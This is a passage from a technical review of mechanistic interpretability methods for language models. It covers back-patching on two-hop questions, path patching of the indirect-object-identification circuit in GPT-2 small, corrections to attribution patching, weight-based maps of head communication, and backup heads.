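Many older methods are special cases of moving a representation to a chosen prompt and layer. The logit lens moves a state to the last layer without transforming it, and the noise-based tracing of Meng and colleagues moves a state to the same layer in a noised copy of the source prompt.

A new target prompt can also make the model describe a hidden state in words. One such prompt lists a few names with descriptions ("Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor") and ends with the placeholder "x", whose hidden state the researcher replaces with the one to be described. For the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales", Vicuna 13B generated a description of a country in the United Kingdom when the state came from layer 1 or 2, a royal title when it came from layer 4, and Diana herself when it came from layer 6.

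The layers above l* can add facts that the inserted state did not contain, so these descriptions need careful interpretation. With late target layers, the generated words can also still attend to the original "x" in the layers below the patch. For "Paris Hilton", the model began to describe a placeholder from layer 7 onward. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this placeholder contamination.

They also used the recipe on questions that require two facts, such as "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script". The model must first find Microsoft, the bridge entity, and then its CEO. They ran the model on "the company that created Visual Basic Script" alone, took the state at the last token, and inserted it at the last token of "The current CEO of". They then checked whether the right name appeared in the next 20 tokens the model generated.

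Of 1,104 such questions, Ghandeharioun and colleagues kept the 46 for which Vicuna 13B could give both facts separately. The model answered 50% of these correctly with the patch, 19.57% without modification, and 35.71% when prompted to think step by step. Patching worked from most source layers, and the best target layers were 6 to 16. On average, it succeeded more often when the target layer was the same as the source layer or lower. The researchers suggest that late target layers fail because the model has already processed the second relation.

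The comparison favours the patch, which counted as correct if any pair of layers worked. A 40-layer model therefore had 1,600 attempts per question with the patch, but only one with each of the other two methods. The patch also required knowing where to split the question. The sample is small and narrow, since 33 of the 46 questions start from the country a food comes from. Ghandeharioun and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept, and it shows that a state built for the first hop can often serve as the input to the second.

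### Running part of a two-hop question again

Many models have trouble answering two-hop questions without writing out the intermediate step. In the controlled training runs of *Physics of Language Models* (2026), this ability only began to appear in the largest models, which had 8 billion parameters and were trained on a trillion tokens of text.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied how pretrained models answer such questions and why they fail. In their example, "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They built 82,020 questions from Wikidata and removed those that a model could answer by a shortcut. For example, they dropped this question if the model also gave "Yoko Ono" after "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". They then compared questions that a model answered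 correctly with ones it got wrong despite knowing both facts.

To locate the first hop, they took the state at "Imagine" from each layer, inserted it into every layer of a description prompt, and sampled three descriptions each time. At least one description named the bridge entity in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it had answered correctly. The entity typically first appeared in the early layers. They did the same with the state at "is" to locate the second hop. For correctly answered questions, the answer appeared in 71% to 86% of cases, usually in the middle or upper-middle layers.

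The bridge information also has to reach "is". Biran and colleagues looked for this transfer by blocking attention in windows of seven layers, applying the logit lens to sublayer outputs, and describing the state at "is". They detected it with at least one method in 71% to 97% of cases, mostly in the middle layers.

Biran and colleagues' main hypothesis from these results was that lower layers resolve "the performer of Imagine" to Lennon, the bridge entity, and upper layers must then find his spouse. If the model resolves the bridge entity late, the remaining layers may not hold the fact about his spouse, even though lower layers do. To test this with back-patching, they saved a state from one layer, reran the same prompt, and inserted the state at the same position in an earlier layer, so that the model could use the lower layers again.

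The table shows the average layer at which the bridge entity could first be decoded at the end of the first hop ("Imagine" in the example), and the share of failed questions that at least one back-patch corrected.

| Model | Layers | Bridge decodable, answered questions | Bridge decodable, failed questions | Corrected by patching "Imagine" | Corrected by patching "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
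| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

### Does the first hop finish too late?

The timing evidence is mixed. The bridge entity appeared later in failed questions in four of the six models, though the delay in LLaMA 2 7B was only 0.2 layers. In Pythia 6.9B it appeared slightly earlier in failed questions, yet this model had the highest correction rate at "Imagine". Late resolution may explain some failures, but these averages don't suggest that it explains most of them.

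The correction rates are also hard to interpret, because a question counts as corrected if any pair of layers works. There are 496 ways to move a state to a lower layer in a 32-layer model and 3,160 in an 80-layer one. If each of 496 patches had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by accident, at least one would succeed for 39% of questions. Patches are not independent, because neighbouring pairs of layers tend to give similar results, so this calculation only shows how much the counting rule could matter. The same rule explains why back-patching kept 100% of correct answers correct, since a question passes if one patch preserves its answer, even if hundreds of others make it wrong.

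In LLaMA 2 13B, patches at "is" worked best when they moved a representation from an upper layer to a lower one, as the hypothesis predicts. Patches at "Imagine" worked best when the source layer was also a lower one. Biran and colleagues think this gives the model a better chance to finish the first hop.

Biran and colleagues report no control that inserts an unrelated state. In *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?*, Serval (2026) used such a control in a test of two-step weekday arithmetic with SmolLM3-3B, inserting the state from another prompt with a different answer. Serval searched 78 pairs of layers on 210 questions and then retested the best two pairs.

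In the first run, moving the last token's state from layer 16 to layer 13 gave 36.7% accuracy, against 29.0% for the control, and moving it from layer 19 to layer 10 gave 33.3%, against 31.9%. In a second run on 420 questions, the move from 19 to 10 beat its control by 8.8 points and the move from 16 to 13 by 2.8. In a third run on fresh questions, the move from 16 to 13 beat its control by 8.6 points, while the move from 19 to 10 fell 1 point below its control. Serval concludes that effects of this size are not a reliable signal of where a model computes the second hop. Weekday arithmetic is a different task from factual recall, so the result doesn't establish how many of Biran and colleagues' corrections a control would reproduce. It does show that a raw success rate can be mostly unrelated to the contents of the patched state.

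Extra processing can also reduce accuracy. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) applied back-patching to image tokens in vision-language models, repeating it up to ten times. Accuracy fell after the first repetition in all but one combination of model and task. The paper attributes this to states drifting further from those the layers were trained on.

There is better evidence for the other half of the hypothesis, that upper layers may be unable to use facts stored in lower layers. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 invented facts. Every fact appeared on its own in training, but 5% never appeared in a two-hop example. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions, including some whose first hop came from this 5%, but accuracy stayed near chance when the second hop came from it.

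To test whether the bridge entity was the source of the errors, Zhang and colleagues replaced its layer-5 state with a state for the same entity from a different single fact. They also changed the second relation so that the model could not reuse an answer it had already prepared. The model gave the right answer after the swap more often as training went on, even with states taken from the 5%, so the first hop was working. The upper layers had learned to turn a finished answer into an output when the model was given a single fact, but not to look up that fact from a bridge state.

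Sharing weights between the top four layers and the bottom four raised accuracy on questions with an unfamiliar second hop to 97% when the first hop was familiar and 84% when it was not. This result supports Biran and colleagues' view that the second hop needs abilities found in lower layers, but the bridge state was not late, and it was also in the wrong format for reuse. In the standard model, the bridge state at layer 5 had a cosine similarity of about zero with the same entity's ordinary state at layer 1, compared with 0.81 in the shared-weight model. Back-patching might therefore fail in the standard model even if the only problem were a lack of usable layers.

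### When the answer appears before the bridge

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) dispute that models resolve the hops in order. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, they applied the same description method to questions with two to four hops in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. For each question, they compared the first layer that revealed the first bridge entity at the subject with the first layer that revealed the answer at the last token.

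For two-hop questions in Llama 3, the bridge appeared at layer 4.6 on average and the answer at layer 10.1, which agrees with Biran and colleagues. For three-hop questions, the averages were 4.1 and 4.6. For four-hop questions the order reversed, and the bridge appeared at 5.6 and the answer at 4.2. The order also varied between questions with the same number of hops. Where both entities were decodable, the answer appeared at an earlier layer than the bridge in 37% of two-hop questions, 46% of three-hop questions and 70% of four-hop questions.

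To explain this, Liu and colleagues extend the account of Geva and colleagues, in which MLPs recall facts about a subject and later attention extracts the relevant one. They propose that recall also happens across tokens. By the last token, the context may make "Yoko Ono" likely even if the model has not worked out "John Lennon" first. They describe the prediction as a mixture of routes, which for the two-hop example amounts to

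P(Ono) ≈ P(stepwise) × P(Lennon | Imagine, performer) × P(Ono | Lennon, spouse) + P(direct) × P(Ono | direct) + other routes

On this view, early recall of the answer works like an intuition that biases the final choice, and the stepwise pattern is only the most likely route. Back-patching then helps because inserting a deep state into a shallow layer makes up for weak early recall, whether or not the first hop happened late. Liu and colleagues offer this as an interpretation and did not test it with back-patching experiments.

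The order in which entities become decodable is weak evidence about the order in which the model computes them. The target run's own layers may derive the answer from a state that contains only the information needed to compute it. Early states also produce noisy descriptions, and common answers such as countries can appear by chance. Liu and colleagues tried to remove such cases by discarding the 90% of descriptions least similar to the question. With this filter, the four-hop gap in Llama 3 fell from 1.4 layers to 0.2. In GPT-J, the answer appeared after the first bridge on average for every number of hops, with or without the filter.

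They tested which early states matter by inserting noised states into clean runs. In GPT-J, damaging early states at the last few tokens did more harm than damaging the subject, and the gap grew with more hops. In Llama 3, where the order reversed, damaging the last tokens had a much weaker effect than damaging the subject. Early recall of the answer may therefore influence predictions in some models, but the reversed order alone does not establish that it does.

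### Changing the intermediate entity

A more direct test of stepwise reasoning is to change the bridge entity and see whether the answer changes to match. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this in Claude 3.5 Haiku with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They replaced the model's MLP neurons with 30 million features that are easier to interpret and drew an attribution graph, which links features by their estimated effects on one another for a single prompt. The graph contained a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

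Lindsey and colleagues then intervened in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left those for "say a capital" largely unchanged. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Changing the intermediate state can therefore change the answer even though the prompt still contains "Dallas". This is one selected example, and the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

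Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tried feature swaps on a larger scale in Gemma-2-2B. Across 2,450 pairs of US states, they redirected the answer to the intended capital in 72.8% of cases, compared with 0.7% for random features matched in number and layer. In three other domains, the rate ranged from 19% for painters to 78% for books. They scored each pair by the best of seven combinations of city, state and capital features, and adjusted the strength when a swap failed. They ran the same search with the random features, so the search alone cannot explain the gap. But a successful combination may include features for the new capital itself, which could produce the answer without a second hop.

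*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) separates these effects better in vision-language models. When the model saw a picture of the Canadian flag, changing only the country-related components turned the answer "Ottawa, Ontario" into "Athens, Attica". On a question about airport codes, changing Denmark to Jamaica turned "CPH" into "SIN" instead of the correct "KIN". Changing the capital as well gave better control over the answer. Changing the country alone can thus redirect a chain of several steps, but not always to the correct answer.

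The time of the swap matters too. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studied a model that computes a series of internal vectors before it answers. The researchers swapped states between prompts that had the same last input but different intermediate results. Swaps at the start of the series produced the other prompt's answer in 90% of cases. By the fifth vector the rate was 0.5%, presumably because the model had already used the intermediate result.

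None of these experiments changes the bridge entity inside a back-patched run, which would help distinguish between the two explanations of back-patching. A researcher could choose one pair of layers using a first set of failed questions, apply it to a second set, and keep the questions it corrects. The researcher would then edit the state before inserting it. For the question about "Imagine", one edit would replace the part that represents John Lennon with the part for David Bowie, and another would remove whatever already represents Yoko Ono.

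If back-patching lets lower layers carry out the second hop, the first edit should change the answer to Bowie's wife, Iman, while the second should have little effect, because the model can retrieve Ono again from Lennon. If back-patching works by strengthening early recall of the answer, the answer should remain "Yoko Ono" after the first edit but not after the second. Edits of the same size in random directions would show how much damage editing itself causes. In Liu and colleagues' account, the two kinds of recall can reinforce each other, so both edits might change the answers to some questions.

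## Tracing connections between attention heads

A residual vector combines the outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs, so copying the whole vector between runs cannot show which head supplied the information or which later head used it. Copying a single head's output shows whether that head supplied the information, but not which later head used it, because every later component can receive that output. Researchers have to change one connection at a time to find out which heads depend on which.

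### Three routes into a head

The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" should continue with "Mary". An attention head at the final "to" can supply the name by attending to "Mary" and copying it. An earlier head can influence this head in three ways. If it writes at the final "to", it changes the later head's query, and the later head may attend to "John" instead. If it writes at "Mary", it can change the key, which alters how much attention "Mary" receives, or the value, which alters what the later head copies when it attends to "Mary".

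The first two routes both act on the match score. Richard Wang separates them in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* by splitting each residual vector into the earlier head's output u and everything else, x. With Q for the product of the later head's query and key matrices, the score between the reading position r and the source position c is proportional to

(x_r + u_r)ᵀ Q (x_c + u_c) = x_rᵀQx_c + x_rᵀQu_c + u_rᵀQx_c + u_rᵀQu_c

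The first term doesn't involve the earlier head. The second is the earlier head's influence through the key, the third is its influence through the query, and the fourth depends on both. The score then goes through a softmax, so its effect on attention depends on the scores of all the other positions. The value route is simpler because the later head's output is a linear function of the values when the attention weights are fixed.

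### Path patching step by step

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) introduced path patching to measure the effect of one head, the sender, on a chosen input of another, the receiver. The method needs an original prompt and a new prompt that lacks the information of interest.

1. Run the model on both prompts and save every head's output.
2. Start another run on the original prompt. Give the sender its output from the new prompt, and freeze every other head at its original output.
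3. Let the MLPs and normalisation steps recompute, and record the query, key or value that the receiver would now have.
4. Run the original prompt once more with nothing changed except that query, key or value. Let everything after it recompute normally.
5. Measure how far the logit difference has moved.

Freezing the other heads in step 2 blocks every route that passes through a third head. Without MLPs in between, the receiver's input would change from x to x + u′ − u, where u and u′ are the sender's outputs on the original and the new prompt. MLPs between the two heads can add to this change, so a "direct" effect here may pass through MLPs but not through another attention head. To measure a head's direct effect on the answer, the researcher uses the final residual vector as the receiver.

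### Indirect object identification, traced from the answer

Wang and colleagues used path patching to map the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. Across 100,000 prompts, the model's average logit difference between the right name and the repeated one was 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time. For the new prompts, they kept each sentence's template but used three unrelated names, so no name was repeated and there was no single right answer. They numbered layers and heads from 0, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

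Wang and colleagues first patched the path from each of the 144 heads to the final residual vector at "to". Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference. These are the name movers, which attend mostly to "Mary". To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the residual vectors at name tokens after the first MLP and multiplied them by each head's value and output matrices and then by the unembedding. The original name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of cases for all three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised the logit difference, because these two negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to.

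Wang and colleagues traced the name movers' queries to find out why these heads attend to "Mary" rather than "John". They chose the queries because the values appeared to be simple copies, and "Mary" comes too early in the prompt for its key to contain much about the task. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 had a large effect through the queries. Patching all four connections at once moved the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John", which is direct evidence that the later heads' behaviour depends on the earlier ones. Wang and colleagues call these four earlier heads S-inhibition heads because they inhibit attention to the subject, "John".

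The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", and they could be passing on either the name itself or the position of its first occurrence. Wang and colleagues separated these by taking the four heads' outputs from altered prompts. Swapping "Mary" with the first "John" reverses the position signal but keeps the repeated name. Using random names in the same places preserves the position signal but makes the name signal useless. The table gives the resulting logit differences.

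| Name signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

These results are close to the sum of a position effect and a name effect, 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name. Each signal is 1 if original and −1 if reversed, and the name signal is 0 if random. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. The position signal also seems to be relative, because replacing the heads' outputs with those from prompts with a longer opening, but the same distance between the two "John"s, left the logit difference almost unchanged.

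The S-inhibition heads have information about the first "John" but do not attend to it directly, so they must get it from the second "John". Path patching into their values identified four heads at that position as the main sources. Two are duplicate-token heads, which attend from the second "John" to the first. The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend to the word after the first "John", here "went". This is the attention pattern of an induction head, which helps the model continue repeated text. After a sequence A B … A, an induction head attends to B and raises the score for B as the next token.

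An induction head can find "went" only if the vector there encodes that "John" came just before. Wang and colleagues tested this by patching into the induction heads' keys at "went" and found two previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11, which copy information from each token to the next. The chain thus uses all three routes, with the previous-token heads acting on the induction heads through keys, the induction and duplicate-token heads acting on the S-inhibition heads through values, and the S-inhibition heads acting on the name movers through queries.

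To check the position signal further, they patched the outputs of the induction and duplicate-token heads together. Patching in outputs from prompts with a different position signal lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Patching in outputs from prompts with another repeated name in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect.

### How well the circuit holds up

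The full circuit has 26 heads: three name movers, two negative name movers, four S-inhibition heads, three duplicate-token heads, four induction heads, two previous-token heads, and eight backup name movers that take over when the regular ones are ablated. Three of the duplicate-token and induction heads have less distinct attention patterns; Wang and colleagues found these heads by tracing the S-inhibition heads' keys. Each head belongs to the circuit only at the positions where it performs its function, and these make up 1.1% of all head-position pairs.

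Wang and colleagues evaluated the circuit in three ways, including tests of faithfulness and minimality. To test faithfulness, they replaced every head output outside the circuit with its average over three-name prompts of the same template. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit alone retained 87% of the model's performance. To test minimality, they checked whether each head in the circuit mattered once certain other heads had been removed. They found that every head could then change the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value.

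The third criterion, completeness, is the hardest to meet. If a circuit contains everything the model uses, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model should have the same effect. The effects were similar when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or a whole group such as the name movers. But when they searched for the worst cases, they found sets of heads whose removal left the two logit differences up to 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original value. The circuit must therefore leave out some of the ways the model does the task. Measuring faithfulness could not have revealed this, because a smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference but was less complete.

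The circuit also led to a correct prediction about errors. If the model finds the answer by ruling out repeated names, repeating "Mary" should cause more errors. After an extra sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John". Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

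All of these tests left the MLPs running. Ablating any single MLP except the first did little harm, but ablating all those after the first made the model unable to do the task. The 26 heads thus describe how information moves between positions, and they depend on MLP computations that Wang and colleagues did not trace.

### Why exact tests become too costly

Wang and colleagues kept the search manageable by looking only for senders to heads they had already identified, which can miss connections to other heads. Testing every connection takes far longer. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and each pair can connect by query, key or value, which makes 28,512 connections. Testing each one with one extra run on each of 200 prompts takes 5.7 million runs. Pythia-6.9B has 1.5 million such connections. Distinguishing token positions or single neurons raises the count much further.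 Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that for a 1,024-token prompt, there are 2.7 billion neuron activations to test in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, replaces these runs with an estimate. Let a be a component's activation in the original run, a′ its activation in the other run, and M the measure, such as the logit difference. Then

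estimated effect = (a′ − a) · (gradient of M with respect to a)

The gradient gives the rate at which M changes with each entry of a, and the estimate assumes that this rate stays constant from a to a′. Two forward passes produce the activations and one backward pass produces the gradients for every component, so the compute needed per prompt hardly depends on the number of components. To estimate the effect of a connection, the researcher multiplies the change in the sender's output by the gradient that reaches the residual stream through the receiver's query, key or value.

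### When the gradient misleads

The estimate fails if M doesn't change at a constant rate. Suppose a head divides its attention between "Mary" and "John" and adds 4 times its weight on "Mary" to the logit difference. That weight is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the match score for "Mary" minus the match score for "John". In the original run, s is 5 and the weight is 0.993. A patch lowers s to −1 and the weight to 0.269, so the logit difference falls by 2.90. But at s = 5, the slope of the logit difference with respect to s is only 0.027. Attribution patching multiplies this slope by the change of −6 in s and predicts a fall of 0.16, about one eighteenth of the true effect.

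Kramár and colleagues found many such misses among queries and keys in Pythia-12B. To fix this, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the steps after them. This gives the right answer in the example because the logit difference depends linearly on the weight. Recomputing the weights for all queries and keys together takes less time than two forward passes.

Kramár and colleagues identified a second kind of miss, in which two effects nearly cancel. If a head raises the logit difference by 2.0 directly and lowers it by 1.8 through later layers, its true effect is 0.2. Overestimating the indirect effect by 10%, as 1.98, shrinks the estimate to 0.02. To reduce this risk, they repeat the backward pass once for each layer with the gradient through that layer set to zero, then average the absolute values of the estimates. They treat the result as a ranking and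 recommend testing the highest-ranked components with real patches. Testing removes false alarms, but it finds a missed component only if the researcher goes far enough down the list.

In June 2026, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analysed the error itself. If δ is the change a′ − a, then

true effect = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M, which describes how the gradient changes as the activation moves. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. Zhang and Wang's diagnosis is that most of the error comes from the response of the later network, not from the nonlinearity at the patched component. For MLP neurons, the curvature of the whole downstream computation was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with the local curvature alone gave errors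 above 750%, which was worse than no correction. They did not compare their method with Kramár and colleagues' remedy, so the diagnosis does not rule out that recomputing attention works well for queries and keys.

Their correction adds the term ½ δᵀHδ. A second backward pass can compute the product Hδ directly, without computing the whole matrix H. In the example above, the extra term increases the predicted fall from 0.16 to 0.63, still far below 2.90. For changes this large, Zhang and Wang divide the path from a to a′ into equal steps and apply the correction at each one. Three steps give 3.09 in the example, an error of about 7%.

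The next table shows some of their results for attention heads. The error is averaged over the five heads with the largest true effects and given as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
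| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

The correction worked well for IOI in GPT-2 and Llama, but in Pythia-410M the patches were too large for a single step, which made the results much worse. Errors for factual recall stayed around 40% or more even with five steps. Zhang and Wang had replaced one token in these factual prompts with a random one.

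They also provide a reliability score that warns of inaccurate estimates without requiring the true effect. The score is the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the attribution estimate, so in the example it is 0.47/0.16, or about 3. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half. However, it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those were that far off.

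The heads it flagged in GPT-2 included 4.11, a previous-token head in the IOI circuit. This head ranks 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moved it up to 12th. A researcher who checked only the top 20 heads by uncorrected attribution score would have missed this head, where the induction route starts.

Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head and prompt for the one-step correction, and ten for the five-step version. An exact patch of one head's output takes a single forward pass, so patching a short list of flagged heads directly may take less compute and be more accurate. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (October 2026) measures a limited number of components exactly and uses the errors in their estimates to adjust the estimates for the rest. The method relies on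 three patterns: a few components account for most of the total error, the errors on a single prompt tend to have the same sign, and each component's error is similar across prompts of the same task.

### Tracing backwards without intervening

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, dispense with patches and gradients altogether. Their method starts from the final vector at the last position and works down through the network. Each vector is the sum of the vectors that flow into it: the previous residual vector, plus either the MLP's output or one contribution from each head and source position. The method scores each contribution z by its closeness to the sum y:

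closeness(z, y) = max(‖y‖ − ‖z − y‖, 0)

Here ‖·‖ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. For example, the vectors (3, 1) and (1, 1) add up to (4, 2), so their scores are 6 − 2 = 4 and 6 − 4 = 2, and their shares of the importance are two thirds and one third. The method keeps every connection whose share exceeds a threshold, moves to the vectors at the other end of those connections, and repeats the procedure until it reaches the input.

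Because the method needs only one forward pass, Ferrando and Voita could trace IOI on 50 examples in 5 seconds, compared with a reported 8 minutes for an automated search based on patching. The routes in GPT-2 small consisted largely of heads from the known circuit, but also included several that were active on almost every prompt. When they subtracted the routes for three-name prompts, these general-purpose heads disappeared, as did the previous-token heads, which were active with or without a repeated name.

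The method can also reveal that a contrast prompt was poorly chosen. In the greater-than task, the model completes a sentence about an event that lasted, for example, from the year 1732 to the year 17–, and the last two digits should exceed 32. Earlier patching work had used contrast prompts whose start year ended in "01". Ferrando and Voita found that the heads for this task were just as active with "01", presumably because the model must still choose a larger number. Those heads became less important with "00", which rules out only "00" itself.

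The method is fast, but it measures a contribution's share of a vector, not its effect on the answer, and a large contribution may carry information that later layers ignore. A contribution that points directly away from the sum always scores zero, however much it changes the prediction, so the method can overlook components that remove information. It also takes the attention weights as given, so the graph can show that a name mover copied from "Mary" but not which heads made it attend there. An S-inhibition head may appear in the graph because its output is a large part of the vector at "to", but its role is to change a query, and only an intervention on that query would confirm this.

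### A map drawn from the weights

The communication map uses no prompts at all. For each earlier head and each route into a later one, Wang calculates a coupling score from the trained weights:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ × ‖W‖)

W is the matrix the earlier head uses to write to the residual stream, R is the matrix the later head uses to read from it through its query, key or value, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C is 0 if the later head reads from none of the directions the earlier head writes in. For randomly oriented matrices, the expected value of C² is 1/d, where d is the width of the residual stream (768 in GPT-2 small). The score extends the composition score that Elhage and colleagues used on individual pairs of heads.

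Most trained pairs are far from the random level, so Wang counts a pair as a link only if it stands out from other pairs with the same route and the same distance between layers. Of the 28,512 possible connections in GPT-2 small, 1,051 met this criterion. The median distance between linked heads was five layers, compared with four for all eligible pairs. Only 6.4% of head pairs in adjacent layers had a link, compared with 11.5% of pairs seven layers apart and 13.9% of pairs ten layers apart.

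Wang compared each pair only with others at the same distance, so these percentages do not show that coupling is strongest over long distances. Measured against random orientation, coupling was most common where heads in layers 2 to 6 write to the next one to three layers. Both results show connections beyond neighbouring layers. The map also agrees with path patching on an important link, with head 4.11 writing most strongly into the keys of every induction head.

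Wang then used the links to divide the heads into communities. One contains 30 heads, including the five that behave most like induction heads on repeated text and two of the three name movers. To test this community, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, and measured how much better it predicted the copy than the original. The table below gives the share of this advantage that each ablation removed for GPT-2 small, whose result was described earlier, and for five other models, each with its own community. One control ablates random heads, matching the community's number in each layer. The other ablates the same total number of heads from outside the community, in any layer.

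| Model | Heads in community | Top five induction heads only | Whole community | Control, same layers | Control, same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |
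| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |

A figure above 100% means the model predicted the copy worse than the original. The evidence is strongest for the two smaller GPT-2 models. In Pythia-2.8B, the community includes over 40% of all heads, and half the heads in the same-layer control came from the community, so only the same-size control is informative. In GPT-Neo, random heads did almost as much damage as the community, and Wang does not count this model as evidence.

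The ablation tests whether a group of heads matters, not whether the links within it carry information. Wang acknowledges that the map shows which connections the weights permit, and that two strongly coupled heads might not pass useful information between them on a given prompt. The map can narrow the list of connections to test with path patching.

### Weak effects and changing roles

In GPT-2 medium, ablating the top five induction heads removed only 4.7% of the copying advantage, while ablating the other heads in their community removed 75.4%. This is a problem for any method that starts with the strongest heads and works backwards. If fifty heads each contribute 2% of an effect, each connection may be too weak to distinguish from noise, which would end the trace early.

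In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (May 2026), Nguyen, Dang and Inoue studied five models with up to 30 billion parameters and found that, within the same task, some effects were concentrated in a few heads and others were spread across many. The models wrote out a chain of deductions from given facts and rules. At each step they had to choose a premise, decide whether to add another, and choose a rule. Restoring about 3% of the heads at the position just before each decision recovered nearly all of the logit difference for choosing a premise or a rule, and 60% to 85% for deciding whether to add another premise. The heads that read the facts and rules in the prompt were in earlier layers, and restoring the same number of them recovered much less for most kinds of information. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that many heads carry overlapping information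 about the prompt, so no small set is enough to restore it or necessary to keep it.

They also linked pairs of heads with a variant of path patching that doesn't freeze the other components, so the links show total dependence rather than direct connections.

Some heads had several roles. In Llama-3.1-8B, head 24 in layer 17 helped choose both premises and rules, and two heads in layer 10 read both the content of the rules and the premise the model had just selected. Ablating the heads for all three decisions reduced accuracy on the synthetic deductions to almost zero, but it also lowered scores on a test of general knowledge, so these heads are not exclusive to deduction. Nguyen and colleagues used zero ablation, which may account for some of this damage.

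A head's role can also change with the prompt. On repeated random tokens, heads 5.5 and 6.9 in GPT-2 small raise the score of the token that came next the first time, which is why they are called "induction heads". In the IOI circuit, the same kind of attention pattern marks where "John" appeared before. Predicting "went", the word that followed "John", would not help with this task. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the two heads produce this position signal.

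## Compensation and interaction between components

Wang and colleagues used path patching to identify three name mover heads that write the answer in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit. When they ablated all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads changed their output and made up for most of the loss. Judged by this ablation alone, the name movers would seem to barely matter.

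### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

To find the heads that had taken over, Wang and colleagues repeated path patching in the ablated model and selected the eight heads with the largest direct effect on the logit difference. Before the ablation, four of these backup name movers resembled ordinary name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one mainly copied the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subject of each clause.

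Gong and colleagues measured how much the backup name movers compensate on their own set of prompts. Ablating the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they repeated the ablation with the backups' outputs fixed at their values from the intact run, the logit difference was a further 0.57 lower. Without the backups' response, the ablation would therefore have lowered the logit difference by about 0.85 instead of 0.28.

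Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout caused the compensation, because it randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so rewards redundancy. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout.

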